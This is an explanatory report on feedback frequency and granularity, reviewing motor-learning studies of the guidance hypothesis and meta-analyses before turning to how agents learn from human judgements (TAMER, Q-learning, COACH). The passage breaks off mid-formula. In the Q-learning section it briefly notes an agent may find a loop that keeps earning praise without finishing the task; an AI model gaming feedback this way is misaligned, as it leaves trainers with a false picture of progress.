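# How often and how finely to give feedback when humans train learning agents

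## What do frequency and granularity of feedback mean?

Feedback frequency is the share of opportunities on which a teacher gives a learner feedback. Feedback granularity is the amount of behaviour that one piece of feedback covers, which may be a single step, a stretch of steps or the whole attempt. Psychologists have studied feedback frequency in human motor skills, such as aiming and timing, since at least the 1950s. Their best-known idea about it, the guidance hypothesis, is that feedback after every attempt helps people while they practise but leaves them worse off once it stops. Computer scientists who train artificial agents with human judgements have to choose both a frequency and a granularity. The two fields divide practice into different units, so it is hard to discuss whether the human research bears on that choice without defining terms carefully.

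### Feedback to people

A person throwing a dart feels the arm move and sees where the dart lands. Any information a coach adds is augmented feedback, which *Self-Controlled Feedback and Behavioral Outcomes in Motor Skill Learning* (Wang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) defines as performance-related information from an external source that supplements the learner's own senses. The early frequency experiments used one kind of augmented feedback, knowledge of results (KR), which is information about a movement's outcome and is usually given after the attempt. Another kind, knowledge of performance, is about the movement itself. In an example from the review *The Role of Augmented Feedback on Motor Learning*, a golf instructor gives KR by reporting that the ball went into the right rough, and knowledge of performance by pointing out a short backswing.

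In laboratory studies, knowledge of results (KR) can be as simple as a single number. Schmidt and Shapiro (1988), in *Optimizing Feedback Utilization in Motor Skill Training*, had students push a slide along a track, reversing direction twice, aiming to take exactly 550 milliseconds. The KR was their actual time.

Feedback frequency can be absolute or relative. *Does Frequent Augmented Feedback Really Degrade Learning?* (Marschall, Bund and Wiemeyer, 2007) quotes the definitions from a 1984 review by Salmoni, Schmidt and Walter. Absolute frequency is the number of times the learner gets knowledge of results (KR), and relative frequency is that number divided by the number of trials. A player who hears the result of 50 throws out of 100 has an absolute frequency of 50 and a relative frequency of 50%. Different schedules can give the same percentage. The coach might comment on every other throw,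 or on nearly every throw at first and hardly any by the end, which researchers call fading.

An experiment on feedback frequency typically has an acquisition phase, in which groups practise under different schedules, followed by one or more tests. A retention test measures the practised task again after a delay, and a transfer test measures a related task or the same task under new conditions. *Effect of Reduced Feedback Frequencies on Motor Learning* (Marco-Ahulló, Villarrasa-Sapiña and colleagues, 2024) included practice and both kinds of test. Sixty young adults tried to keep a seesaw platform level while standing on it. They took a pre-test, practised for twelve 30-second trials, then took a post-test immediately and a retention test 24 hours later. During practice, one group saw its own sway on a screen in real time on every trial, two others saw theirs on 67% and 33% of trials, and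 a control group never did. No group saw its sway during the tests. Each test also included a transfer task that no group had practised, on a platform that tipped sideways instead of forwards and backwards.

### Agents and their trainers

An agent is a program that repeatedly observes its situation and picks an action. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick actions. A reward is a number the agent receives after acting, and learning means adjusting the policy to make the total reward over time as large as possible. Many tasks break naturally into episodes, which are self-contained runs with a beginning and an end. *Reinforcement Learning*, by Sutton and Barto, gives plays of a game and trips through a maze as examples.

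Usually a programmer specifies in advance what earns a reward, but a person can instead watch the agent at work and judge what it does. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021), in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, compare this person to a sports coach, who often can't perform at the athlete's level but can still tell good play from bad. In this report, "trainer" means this person or any program that stands in for them in a simulation, and "evaluative feedback" means the trainer's judgements. Unlike an instruction or a demonstration, a thumbs-down marks an action as poor without showing which action would have been better, so the agent has to find that out by trying others.

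### A robot arm and five quantities

For example, a robot arm might make 20 moves in each attempt to reach a target. Each attempt is an episode, and training lasts 100 episodes, or 2,000 moves. After every fourth move, the trainer presses a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button to judge that one move.

This schedule fixes five quantities that are easy to confuse. The frequency is 25% of moves, and the granularity is one move. The delay between a piece of behaviour and the feedback on it is close to zero. The information in each message is a choice between two buttons, and the total amount is 500 messages. Each row of the table after the first changes only one of the five.

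| What the trainer does | Frequency (share of moves) | Granularity | Delay | Possible messages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges every fourth move, for 100 attempts | 25% | 1 move | None | 2 | 500 |
| Judges every move, for 25 attempts | 100% | 1 move | None | 2 | 500 |
| Judges the last four moves together | 25% | 4 moves | None | 2 | 500 |
| Saves the verdicts for the end of the attempt | 25% | 1 move | Up to 16 moves | 2 | 500 |
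| Gives a score from 1 to 10 | 25% | 1 move | None | 10 | 500 |
| Carries on for 200 attempts | 25% | 1 move | None | 2 | 1,000 |

In the second row, the total stays at 500 only because practice shrinks from 100 attempts to 25. The total is the frequency multiplied by the number of opportunities, so nobody can change the frequency while holding both the total and the amount of practice fixed. Schmidt and Shapiro found this problem in earlier human studies, which gave every group 10 KRs but varied the number of trials. A group with KR on 10% of trials therefore practised ten times as much as a group with KR on all of them, and any advantage it showed later could have come from the extra practice. In their own design, one group received 102 KRs in 102 trials, another 34 in 102, and a third 34 in 34. The first two groups had the same amount of practice, and the last two received the same total.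 No single comparison isolates frequency, but the three groups together let an experimenter check whether the total alone explains the result.

Granularity matters because coarse feedback doesn't show which action caused a failure. If the arm misses and the trainer gives only a thumbs-down for the whole attempt, any of the 20 moves may have been at fault. In *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) describe a spectrum from single states and actions through segments and episodes to an agent's overall behaviour. For part of this range, researchers working on language models use the terms outcome supervision, which means judging only the final result, and process supervision, which means judging the intermediate steps.

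Delay has a close human counterpart in summary feedback, where the learner gets the results of a set of trials only after finishing the whole set. *New Conceptualizations of Practice* (Schmidt and Bjork, 1992) describes an experiment in which people saw a graph of their errors after every trial, every 5 trials or every 15 trials. Everyone eventually found out their error on every trial. Marschall and colleagues therefore distinguish schedules that withhold information from schedules that only present it less often, and a study of "reduced feedback" may involve either.

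A thumbs-up or thumbs-down carries at most one bit of information, and a ten-point score carries at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. A correction such as "turn the elbow five degrees further" can carry more, but it is an instruction rather than a pure evaluation. Metz and colleagues treat the range of possible messages as a separate dimension from the stretch of behaviour that a message covers. Terminology varies between papers. *Environment Scaling for Interactive Agentic Experience Collection* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of training environments for language-model agents, uses "density" for how often evaluative signals come and "granularity" for how detailed they are.

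Silence can be informative too. Under a bandwidth schedule, the coach speaks only when an error exceeds some tolerance, so a learner who knows the rule can take silence to mean "close enough". Metz and colleagues raise the same issue for agents, noting that when a trainer is free to comment or not, the system's designer may decide to treat silence as approval. A count of messages would then understate how much feedback the agent had received.

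Frequency also depends on what counts as an opportunity for feedback. If the trainer gives the arm one verdict at the end of every attempt, the frequency is 100% counted by attempts but 5% counted by moves. Motor-learning researchers nearly always count by attempts, so a student who hears a movement time after every trial is in the full-feedback group, which has the most frequent feedback in many of the human experiments. A computer scientist would call the same arrangement sparse feedback, as opposed to dense feedback, which arrives at many or all steps. In much of the work on agents, one number per episode is close to the least feedback a learner gets.

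Dense and sparse feedback also differ in several ways at once. If a person gives one verdict on the arm's whole attempt instead of one on each of its 20 moves, feedback becomes less frequent per move, each verdict becomes coarser, and the total number of verdicts falls by a factor of 20. An experiment that compares only these two conditions can show which works better, but not which of the changes was responsible.

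### Why practice scores mislead

Psychologists long ago stopped assuming, at least in principle, that a training schedule can be judged by how well the learner does while following it. Soderstrom and Bjork (2015), in *Learning Versus Performance*, define learning as the relatively permanent changes in behaviour or knowledge that support long-term retention and transfer. Performance is what an observer can measure during practice or just after it, and it varies for reasons that may not last, such as fatigue, boredom, motivation or the feedback itself.

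Learning can occur without showing in performance. In a 1930 experiment by Tolman and Honzik, which Soderstrom and Bjork recount, rats explored a maze daily for 17 days. One group found food at the goal every day. Another found none until day 11, and until then made as many errors as rats that were never fed there. Once the food appeared, this group's errors dropped almost immediately to the level of the regularly fed group, which showed that the rats had been learning the maze before they were fed there.

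Practice scores can also rank two methods in the wrong order. Schmidt and Bjork describe a 1978 study by Landauer and Bjork in which people saw a name once and then tried to recall it three times. When the three attempts came one after another, people got about 95% right during practice but only 33% half an hour later. With four or five other items between attempts, they got about 43% right during practice and 41% on the later test.

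Schmidt and Bjork recommend waiting until the temporary effects have worn off and then testing every group under the same conditions. In feedback research, that usually means testing without feedback. If one group still received feedback during the test and another did not, the scores would mix what people had learned with the help they were getting. Giving everyone feedback would also make conditions equal, but the learners would keep learning during the test. It would also fail to show how well they perform without feedback, which is often what training is meant to prepare them for. Schmidt and Shapiro, working for the US Army, point out that a soldier on a smoky battlefield may not be able to see whether a shot has hit.

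A no-feedback test could favour people who practised with little feedback, because it resembles their practice. Running the test both with and without feedback can check for this. Shea and Morgan ran a similar check in 1979 on the order of practice. Their participants learned three arm movements either in blocks or in random order. Ten days later, those who had practised in random order did better on both the random and the blocked test, though their advantage was much smaller on the blocked one. Similarity between practice and test may well explain some of the effect, but it can't explain all of it. Winstein and Schmidt later tested retention both with and without feedback for the same reason.

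Agents also need a separate test. Many of them deliberately try some actions at random during training to discover better ones. Zhang and colleagues describe a simple version in which the agent does this with a fixed probability. If the robot arm picks a random move one time in ten, only about 12% of its 20-move attempts (0.9²⁰) will be free of random moves, so its training score may badly understate what it has learned. Some agents also train with hints, extra information in their input that will be absent later, so their scores may overstate what they can do alone. The no-feedback test removes both the trainer and the hints, and experimenters can switch off the random moves at the same time.

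The same test measures dependence on feedback, which is how far performance falls from its training level when the feedback is removed. If an arm hits the target on 90% of attempts with feedback and 60% without it, its dependence is 30 percentage points. The drop means little without the unaided score, because an arm that hits the target on 40% of attempts either way has no dependence but performs worse.

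The test removes something slightly different for a person than for an agent. Feedback on one throw can directly influence a person's next throw. If an agent's designer uses the trainer's judgements only to adjust the policy, and never as input to it, the arm will choose its moves on the first attempt after the trainer leaves exactly as it would have with the trainer present. Removing a hint is different because it changes the policy's input.

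### Two meanings of retention

People forget, which is one reason the delay before a retention test matters. In Schmidt and Shapiro's slide experiment, errors on the no-KR test were about 30% larger after two days than after ten minutes. *Meta-analysis of reduced feedback frequency experiments fails to detect significant change*, a conference abstract, dates the preference for delays of about 24 hours to the late twentieth century. A delayed score reflects both how much people learned and how well they remembered it, and Schmidt and Shapiro acknowledge that a feedback schedule could help with either.

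An agent's skill is stored in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. If nobody adjusts them, a robot arm will respond to the same situation in the same way a year later, so waiting 24 hours before testing it would add nothing. The arm might still do worse after a year because a joint had worn or someone had moved its camera, but that would be a failure to cope with new conditions, which in human learning is a matter of transfer.

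An agent loses skill through further training. If the engineers go on to teach the arm to press buttons, they adjust the same parameters that guided its reaching, and its reaching may get worse. Retention in an agent means skill that survives later training. Researchers measure it with a different experiment, in which they train the arm to reach, train it to press buttons, and then test its reaching again. The human retention test both removes feedback and lets time pass. With an agent, researchers can test for dependence on feedback as soon as training ends and study forgetting separately.

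## Does frequent feedback harm human learning?

For much of the twentieth century, the standard answer was no. Bilodeau and Bilodeau wrote in 1961 that people don't improve without knowledge of results (KR), improve steadily while they get it, and get worse once it stops. *An Evaluation of the Autonomy Support Predictions and Recommendations in OPTIMAL Theory* (McKay, 2020) describes this as the settled view of the time. It seemed to follow that more KR would produce more improvement. But researchers had mostly tested people who were still receiving KR, and the decline after it stopped suggested that part of the improvement depended on continued KR.

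Salmoni, Schmidt and Walter proposed the guidance hypothesis in a 1984 review. It holds that knowledge of results (KR) after every attempt guides a learner towards the right movement, so the learner does well during practice but also comes to depend on KR and does badly once it stops. Someone who gets KR less often should therefore score worse during practice and better on a later test without it. Motor-learning researchers call this a reversal effect. Schmidt restated the idea in 1991 for augmented feedback in general.

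The guidance hypothesis predicts that people who get less feedback during practice will do better on a later test than people who get more. Equal scores wouldn't support the hypothesis, though they would still be useful to a coach, who could give less feedback and get the same skill. Discussions of the evidence often fail to distinguish these two results.

### How feedback could do harm

One proposed mechanism is that frequent feedback keeps learners from paying attention to their own errors. A dart thrower can feel whether a throw went wrong, and with practice can learn to tell how. If a coach announces the error every time, the thrower has little reason to attend to that feeling and may never learn to judge a throw by it. A 2001 experiment by Guadagnoli and Kohl fits this idea well. As McKay describes it, learners who had to estimate their own error before hearing the KR learned more effectively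 under frequent KR. Estimating first shouldn't have helped if the number of messages alone caused the harm. Schmidt and Shapiro had reached a similar view from six experiments, some of them on how well people learn to detect their own errors. They suggested that richer KR makes learners rely on it too much and keeps them from learning features of the task that they will need later.

Brain imaging provides weaker support. Marco-Ahulló and colleagues cite work by Ronsse and colleagues, who gave one group visual feedback and another auditory feedback. During practice, activity in specific sensory areas increased in the visual group, with traces of it even when the feedback was absent. Activity fell in the auditory group. This might mean the visual group had come to depend on the feedback. But the study compared two kinds of feedback, so it provides little evidence about how often to give either.

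Another mechanism is overcorrection. Nobody throws two darts exactly the same way, so even a thrower with perfect aim will scatter them around the target. A thrower who hears about every miss may keep adjusting for errors that were only scatter. Suppose each error is the sum of an aiming error and random scatter with variance σ², and after every throw the thrower shifts their aim to cancel a fraction *k* of the last error. In the long run, the variance of the errors settles at 2σ²/(2 − *k*). With full correction (*k* = 1), the variance is 2σ², twice that of a thrower with perfect aim who never adjusts, and the typical miss is 41% larger. With *k* = 1/4, the typical miss is only 7% larger.

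The harm would continue after the feedback ends, because the thrower's aim stays wherever the last correction left it. If the thrower fully corrects after every throw, the remaining aiming error has variance σ². If the thrower instead kept the same aim for 15 throws, saw all 15 results and then corrected for their average, the remaining variance would be σ²/15. But correcting after every throw removes a large initial error much sooner, so it can help a beginner and hurt someone whose aim is already close.

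It is less clear whether people behave like this. Most experiments average errors over blocks of trials, which hides what a learner did after any particular message, so Marschall and colleagues recommend trial-by-trial analysis. They report that Marschall, Müller and Blischke first tried this in 1997 and could not confirm the hypothesis's assumptions about how learners process feedback, but that a 2005 study by Anderson and colleagues seemed to support one of them.

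The remaining explanation, which researchers call the specificity hypothesis, is that feedback becomes part of the task. Performing without KR is unfamiliar to people who have always practised with it, but not to people who have sometimes practised without it. On this account, frequent feedback needn't have harmed learning.

Marschall and colleagues prefer the specificity account because, in most of the subgroups they examined, the advantage of reduced feedback shrank between an early test and one at least a day later. They reason that the shock of losing feedback is temporary. I don't think their numbers support this very strongly. The advantage shrank from 0.68 to 0.55 standard deviations in experiments with more than 90 practice trials, but it grew from 0.27 to 0.38 in laboratory tasks and from 0.15 to 0.22 across all studies.

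### The experiments behind the hypothesis

Most of the early evidence came from studies of summary feedback, which gives people their results only after a set of trials. Lavery (1962) found that people who got a summary after every 20 trials did worse during practice than people who got KR after each trial, but better on a later test without KR. Schmidt, Young and colleagues (1989) followed this up by comparing summaries of 1, 5, 10 and 15 trials on a fast movement that people had to make in a set time. A summary of one trial is the same as ordinary KR.

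Every group improved with practice, but groups given longer summaries generally performed worse while KR was present. On a delayed test without KR, the longer a group's summaries had been, the smaller its average timing bias was. Marschall and colleagues estimated from 36 participants that longer summaries lowered performance during practice by 0.58 standard deviations. Effects of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 are conventionally considered small, moderate and large.

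Schmidt and colleagues had been looking for a best summary length somewhere in the middle. If feedback both guides learners and makes them reliant on it, very long summaries should guide too little. The 1989 results showed no such optimum, but in another experiment a year later, Schmidt, Lange and Young found that summaries of five trials gave the best retention. Because summaries eventually give learners KR for every trial, these results bear more on when KR arrives than on how much of it people need.

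In their 1990 experiments, Winstein and Schmidt withheld knowledge of results (KR) entirely on some trials while people learned to swing a lever through a set pattern. Their first experiment found no harm from KR on every trial. A later one found an advantage for a group that received KR on 50% of trials, and Marschall and colleagues give it an effect size of 0.67, from 58 people. That group's KR was also faded, meaning that it became less frequent as practice went on. Fading makes sense if guidance is most useful while errors are large, but it leaves unclear whether the advantage came from giving half as much KR or from reducing it gradually.

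Winstein, Pohl and Lewthwaite (1994), in *Effects of physical guidance and knowledge of results on motor learning*, compared KR with physical guidance, a much stronger form of help that moves or stops the learner's limb so that the error can't happen. People practised moving to a target with either KR or physical guidance, given at high frequency or on a faded schedule. Frequent physical guidance led to the worst retention of any condition. Frequent KR did not lead to similarly poor retention, but both high-frequency groups were the least accurate when they had to transfer the skill. For the 20 participants whom Marschall and colleagues included from this study, reduced feedback lowered performance by 1.20 standard deviations in practice but raised it by 0.82 in retention.

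Bandwidth feedback adapts to the learner's errors because the coach gives it only when an error exceeds a set tolerance. Marschall and colleagues describe a 1995 study in which Goodwin and Meeuwsen tested four feedback schedules with people learning to putt a golf ball. During 100 practice putts, one group got knowledge of results (KR) every time, and another got it only when the putt missed the target distance by more than 10%. The tolerance shrank from 20% to 5% for a third group and grew from zero to 20% for the fourth. The group with constant KR did best in practice, but the group with the fixed 10% tolerance did best on both the immediate and the delayed test. A tolerance like this should prevent some overcorrection, because the coach doesn't comment on small misses that may be only random variation.

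Individually, these experiments make a respectable case, but a study can report many measurements, and readers tend to remember the ones that fit the hypothesis. Marschall and colleagues counted 23 results in a 1989 paper by Wulf and Schmidt, which compared KR on 100% and 67% of trials. Six were significant, and only one of those supported the reversal effect.

### When more feedback worked better

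Other experiments found the opposite. In *Frequent feedback enhances complex motor skill learning*, Wulf, Shea and Matschiner (1998) had people make slalom movements on a ski simulator, and frequent feedback helped them learn. A ski simulator requires whole-body coordination, unlike a timed arm movement, and several researchers came to suspect that the tasks in the original experiments had been too simple to generalise from.

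Wulf, Chiviacowsky and colleagues (2010), in *Frequent External-Focus Feedback Enhances Motor Learning*, proposed that the wording of feedback mattered as well as its frequency. In an earlier study by Weeks and Kordus, 12-year-olds learning the soccer throw-in developed better form when they heard feedback after every third throw than after every throw. Most of that feedback concerned parts of the body. Wulf and colleagues suspected that hearing it so often had made the children self-conscious about their movements, and that less frequent feedback helped because it made them less so. Feedback about the effects of the movement, which they call external-focus feedback, might then work better when given more often.

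They tested this on 48 children aged 10 to 12, in four groups of 12. Two groups heard body-related statements and two heard external ones. In each pair, one group got feedback after every throw and the other after every third throw. The wording sometimes differed only slightly, as when "feet should remain on the ground" became a statement about sneakers. Each child made 30 practice throws, then took tests without feedback immediately afterwards and a day later. Two judges who didn't know which group each child was in scored every throw on eight points of technique.

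On the transfer tests, with the target moved closer, the children who had heard external feedback after every throw averaged 5.95 out of 8, against 5.25 for those who had heard it after every third throw. The body-related groups averaged 5.05 with frequent feedback and 5.30 with less. The frequent external feedback group's lead was significant on these tests, but not on the retention tests, where the target was at its practised distance. Throwing accuracy did not differ between the groups on any test, perhaps because every child could see where the ball landed and heard a score after each throw.

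These results count against a simple version of the guidance hypothesis, in which frequent feedback is itself harmful, but they are weak evidence for the alternative. The two body-related groups did not differ significantly, so the experiment did not reproduce the earlier advantage of less feedback that it was designed to explain. McKay and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting bias not external focus*, later reanalysed the literature on the benefits of an external focus and concluded that the effects of attentional focus vary from study to study and are small to nil on average.

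### Does difficulty decide it?

Guadagnoli and Lee's 2004 challenge-point account tries to reconcile the two sets of results. It holds that people learn from practice when it gives them new information they can use. They learn little when practice is too easy to provide that information or too hard for them to make sense of it, so the best level of challenge is in between and rises as they improve. Frequent feedback makes practice easier, so it should help a beginner on a ski simulator, who would otherwise be bewildered, but hold back someone repeating a simple arm movement, who could have worked out the error alone.

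Some evidence suggests that frequent feedback can harm learning, depending on the task and the learner's experience. Guadagnoli, Dornier and Tandy found in 1996 that the best length for a feedback summary depended on how complex the task was and how experienced people were with it. Marschall and colleagues found significant effects of reduced feedback only in laboratory tasks, and no consistent pattern in sporting ones. In their figures, reduced feedback also improved retention more after long practice, when learners would have needed less help.

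Each of these findings has another explanation. Sporting tasks are harder than laboratory ones, but they also tend to let people see the outcome for themselves. A golfer who can watch the ball stop may not need the coach's report, so how often the coach gives it would matter little, whatever the difficulty. Results from children are also hard to reconcile with the challenge-point account. In the introduction to their experiment on children's throwing, Wilkes and co-authors cite earlier research in which children with cerebral palsy benefited from less frequent KR, while typically developing children did not. If throwing is harder for children with cerebral palsy, the challenge-point account would predict the reverse.

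"Difficulty" may also be too coarse a description of how tasks differ. *Reducing Knowledge of Results about Relative versus Absolute Timing* describes earlier suggestions that less KR helps people learn the shared pattern of a set of movements, such as a rhythm, but hurts their learning of how fast to perform it. If so, the same schedule could help one part of a skill while harming another. Marschall and colleagues' meta-analysis does not resolve this. Its abstract links the reversal effect to learning a movement's settings, such as speed. But its results section reports no significant effect for these tasks on their own, only for tasks that involve learning the pattern.

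I worry mainly that the challenge-point account can explain almost any result after the fact. Nobody has an independent measure of difficulty that we could use to predict the optimum for a given person and task. The account may still be right, and it is probably good coaching advice, but mixed results are only weak evidence for it.

### What the pooled studies show

Marschall and colleagues drew their effect sizes from 40 studies. Reduced feedback lowered performance during practice by 0.21 standard deviations and raised it by 0.22 on tests at least a day later. Both effects were statistically significant and in the directions that the guidance hypothesis predicts. An effect of 0.22 is small, with a random person from the reduced-feedback group outscoring a random person from the full-feedback group about 56% of the time.

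The missing studies are a bigger problem than the size of the effect. Marschall and colleagues had to leave out 44 relevant studies that did not report enough statistics, and those studies supported the hypothesis much less often. For late retention, 15 of the 25 included studies supported it, compared with 4 of the 23 excluded ones. Non-significant results counted as failures to support the hypothesis, so the other 19 excluded studies may still have found some effect. But if their effect was zero, adding them to the 21 results behind the late-retention estimate would lower that estimate to about 0.12.

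In the largest analysis, *Meta-analysis of reduced relative feedback frequency effect on motor learning and performance* (2021 preprint, published in a journal in 2022), McKay, Hussien and colleagues combined 75 effects from 61 papers, with 2,228 participants. They found no significant effect of reduced feedback on performance in practice, immediate tests or delayed tests. Comparing practice with the delayed test is the most direct check for a reversal, and the effect did not change significantly between the two. The effects varied considerably across studies, and none of the study differences they examined significantly explained the variation.

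A smaller, preregistered analysis, *Meta-analysis of reduced feedback frequency experiments fails to detect significant change*, covers 37 studies and 1,145 people. It is an undated conference abstract and does not mention the larger analysis, but it used almost the same procedure, which included searching the same two databases, tracing references and running a targeted search for particular authors. The two analyses very probably draw on many of the same experiments, so their results shouldn't be treated as independent.

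| Analysis | Practice | Immediate retention | Delayed retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marschall and colleagues | −0.21 (significant) | 0.15 (not significant) | 0.22 (significant) |
| *Meta-analysis of reduced feedback frequency experiments fails to detect significant change* | Not covered | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| McKay and colleagues | Not significant | Not significant | Not significant |

Positive numbers in the table favour reduced feedback. The delayed estimates in the first two rows are nearly identical, and neither analysis favoured the guidance hypothesis. Marschall and colleagues found two significant averages but judged the support for a general reversal effect to be very limited, because two or three more studies with no effect would pull those averages below 0.2. They concluded that the reversal occurs only under specific conditions. The smaller analysis tested whether the effect grows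 between immediate and delayed retention, but the difference of 0.15 wasn't significant (*p* = .47). It did not compare practice with retention, where the guidance hypothesis predicts the larger change.

### Why "not significant" doesn't mean zero

The studies in the McKay analysis are too small to show that feedback frequency makes no difference. Its 75 effects come from about 30 people each, or 15 to a group if each study compared two equal groups. If the true advantage of reduced feedback is 0.21, a study of that size has about a 9% chance of detecting it. An 80% chance would require around 350 people in each group.

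Small studies also exaggerate the effects they detect. With 15 people in each group, a difference must reach about 0.75 standard deviations to be significant. If the true effect is 0.21, every significant result in its favour will overstate it at least threefold. A journal that preferred significant results would therefore publish many striking reversals even if the real effect were slight. This makes the founding experiments, with effects of 0.6 to 1.2, look much less secure.

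McKay and colleagues ran a z-curve analysis, which estimates the typical power of a group of studies from their significant results, and concluded that the studies were severely underpowered. In related research on motivation during practice, McKay, Bacelar and colleagues (2022) estimated an average power of just 6%. A conventional test comes out significant 5% of the time even when there is no effect.

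Pooling 2,228 people would be enough to estimate the effect to within about 0.08 if all the studies had measured the same effect without bias. But the effects varied more than chance would explain, which makes the average far less certain, and pooling can't recover unpublished results. I think the average benefit of reduced feedback on later tests is probably between 0 and 0.2, though it could well be larger for long practice on simple tasks. A large average benefit looks unlikely, and so does a large average harm, which may be the more useful finding. Marschall and colleagues call it an "exoneration", meaning that a coach need not comment on every attempt.

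### Newer experiments

Recent experiments have not settled the question. In McKay's golf experiment, 72 people made 50 practice putts from behind a screen that hid where the ball stopped, so they had to rely on KR. These conditions should have been ideal for producing dependence. Half received KR after every putt and half on a faded 50% schedule. The next day, the two groups did not differ significantly in retention or transfer. The study was larger than most, but it still had only about a 14% chance of detecting an effect of 0.21.

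Marco-Ahulló and colleagues drew a more positive conclusion, taking their seesaw experiment as support for the guidance hypothesis. People who saw their sway on 67% of trials balanced significantly better after practice than before it, and kept the improvement a day later. The groups with feedback on 33% of trials, on every trial or on none did not improve significantly, and the group with feedback on every trial got worse between the immediate and the delayed test. But the four groups did not differ significantly from one another on any test, and a significant improvement in one group but not in another doesn't show that the first improved more. The groups did change differently over time (*p* = .005), so feedback frequency may have had some effect. The researchers chose their sample size by assuming an effect of 1.3 standard deviations, about six times Marschall and colleagues' estimate.

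They also describe an earlier balance study in older adults, in which giving live feedback on half the trials worked better than giving it on all of them, but so did giving none. Everyone in the study still heard their results afterwards. Live feedback may be a special case, closer to physical guidance than to a score at the end, since it lets people correct a movement while they are still making it.

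Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Self-controlled and low-frequency KP feedback enhances gymnastics skill learning*, ran a much bigger experiment, with 232 students learning a vault. The feedback, called knowledge of performance (KP), was a slow-motion replay with two spoken cues. Some students could have a replay after every attempt, and others after only two in each block of ten. In each condition, either the instructor showed replays on a fixed schedule or the students chose when to watch. Two days later, everyone took tests without replays. They report that the effect of frequency changed significantly between practice and the later tests, and conclude that less frequent replays improved learning, partly by raising motivation and encouraging students to monitor their own progress.

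This is some of the better evidence for reduced feedback, if only because of its size. However, the groups differed in what was available to students, and those in one of the high-frequency groups could decline a replay. The explanation for why reduced feedback worked is also weaker than the comparison between groups. Yang and colleagues measured motivation and self-monitoring with questionnaires and did not manipulate either, so students may have felt more motivated because they were learning well.

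### Letting the learner choose

If the best feedback frequency depends on the person, the learner might be a good judge of it. Experiments on this question usually pair each learner who chooses when to get feedback with a "yoked" partner, who gets feedback on the same trials but has no choice. Any difference between the two should therefore come from the choosing.

Wang and colleagues (2025) pooled 29 studies of learner-chosen feedback and found sizeable benefits of 0.63 standard deviations in retention and 0.68 in transfer, but also statistical signs of publication bias in both. In *Meta-Analytic Findings of the Self-Controlled Motor Learning Literature*, McKay, Yantha and colleagues (2022) estimated a benefit of 0.44 across 52 experiments on choice during practice, but only about 0.11 after accounting for the tendency of significant results to be published. They found no benefit among the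 unpublished experiments. St. Germain and colleagues (2023), in *Exercising choice over feedback schedules during practice is not advantageous*, likewise found no learning advantage in letting people choose their schedule. I would trust the corrected estimate over Wang and colleagues' larger ones, which were not corrected for publication bias. The same bias may also have inflated the early findings on feedback frequency, because those studies were about the same size and came from the same journals.

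### What to carry over to agents

The human research doesn't show what percentage of an agent's actions should get feedback. A 50% schedule once helped people swinging a lever, but that is no reason to expect feedback on half an agent's actions to work better than feedback on all of them. The finding that people seem to lose little when a coach says less may not transfer to agents either. Those people usually had other information to learn from, because they could feel the movement and often see the target. An agent that learns only from its trainer's judgements has nothing to learn from when the trainer is silent.

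The proposed mechanisms are more useful, because we can ask whether each could harm a particular agent. A learner can neglect its own senses only if it has another source of information to rely on. An agent has one if its input includes a hint alongside the ordinary observations. The nearest human parallel is probably frequent physical guidance, which did worst in the 1994 experiment. The specificity account applies to the same kind of agent, since removing the hint changes its input. Neither mechanism obviously applies to an agent whose trainer's judgements only adjust its policy.

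Overcorrection could affect either kind of learner. Any learner that makes a large adjustment after each noisy judgement will adjust to the noise, and the fraction *k* in the dart example corresponds roughly to the size of an agent's learning step. An engineer can shrink that step, or average several judgements before each adjustment, without asking the trainer for less feedback. Explanations based on self-consciousness or motivation have no clear equivalent in such an agent.

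The reversal is worth testing for in agents, where it should be easier to test than in people. The test requires two feedback schedules, scores from during training and after feedback ends, and enough repetitions to detect a small difference. Motor-learning researchers have rarely managed to recruit 350 people per group, but with a simulated trainer, 350 training runs per schedule may require only computing time.

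## How does an agent use human evaluations, and what happens when they stop?

A programmer has to decide how an agent uses a trainer's feedback, such as a thumbs-up. Researchers have mostly used four methods. The agent can learn to predict the trainer's judgements and take the action it expects to be rated highest, count the judgements as reward, use them directly to make recent actions more or less likely, or treat them as evidence about which action the trainer believes is right. The choice of method also determines what the agent does when the trainer gives no feedback, including after the trainer has left.

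### From a judgement to an update

Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, took the predictive approach with TAMER, short for Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement. A TAMER agent keeps an estimate, Ĥ(s, a), of the judgement its trainer would give to action *a* in situation *s*. Whenever the trainer gives a judgement *h*, the agent moves its estimate part of the way towards it:

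Ĥ(s, a) ← Ĥ(s, a) + α[h − Ĥ(s, a)]

The step size α, between 0 and 1, sets how far each evaluation moves the agent's estimate for an action. The agent then takes the action with the highest estimate. It doesn't plan ahead, because Knox and Stone assume that the person has already done so. For example, someone watching Tetris can see that a move will cause trouble later and immediately rate it poorly. A table of every possible Tetris position would be far too large, so their agent computed its estimates from features of the board. As a result, a judgement on one move also changed the estimates for similar moves.

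Treating feedback as ordinary reward requires no new algorithm. Q-learning, one of the standard methods that Najar and Chetouani (2020) describe in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice*, estimates the total reward that will follow from each action:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here *r* is the trainer's feedback, alone or added to a reward from the task, and *s′* is the next situation. The maximum is over the actions available in *s′*, and γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on future reward. Unlike TAMER, this agent takes future reward into account, so it may find a loop of behaviour that keeps earning praise without finishing the task.

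Both methods assume that a trainer judges an action the same way whatever the agent usually does. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*. They asked online workers to train a virtual dog to reach a goal without crossing certain squares, but the dog followed a script. For two episodes, each person saw a bad, mediocre or good dog. In the third, every dog took the same safe but roundabout route. On a scale from −50 to 50, people rated the first step of that route +9.8 on average if they had seen the bad dog, −18.3 if they had seen the mediocre one and −10.8 if they had seen the good one.

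Their algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), therefore treats feedback as an estimate of an action's advantage over the current policy:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

V(s) is the total reward the agent can expect from that situation if it carries on as usual. The update is:

Δθ = α f ∇ ln π(a | s)

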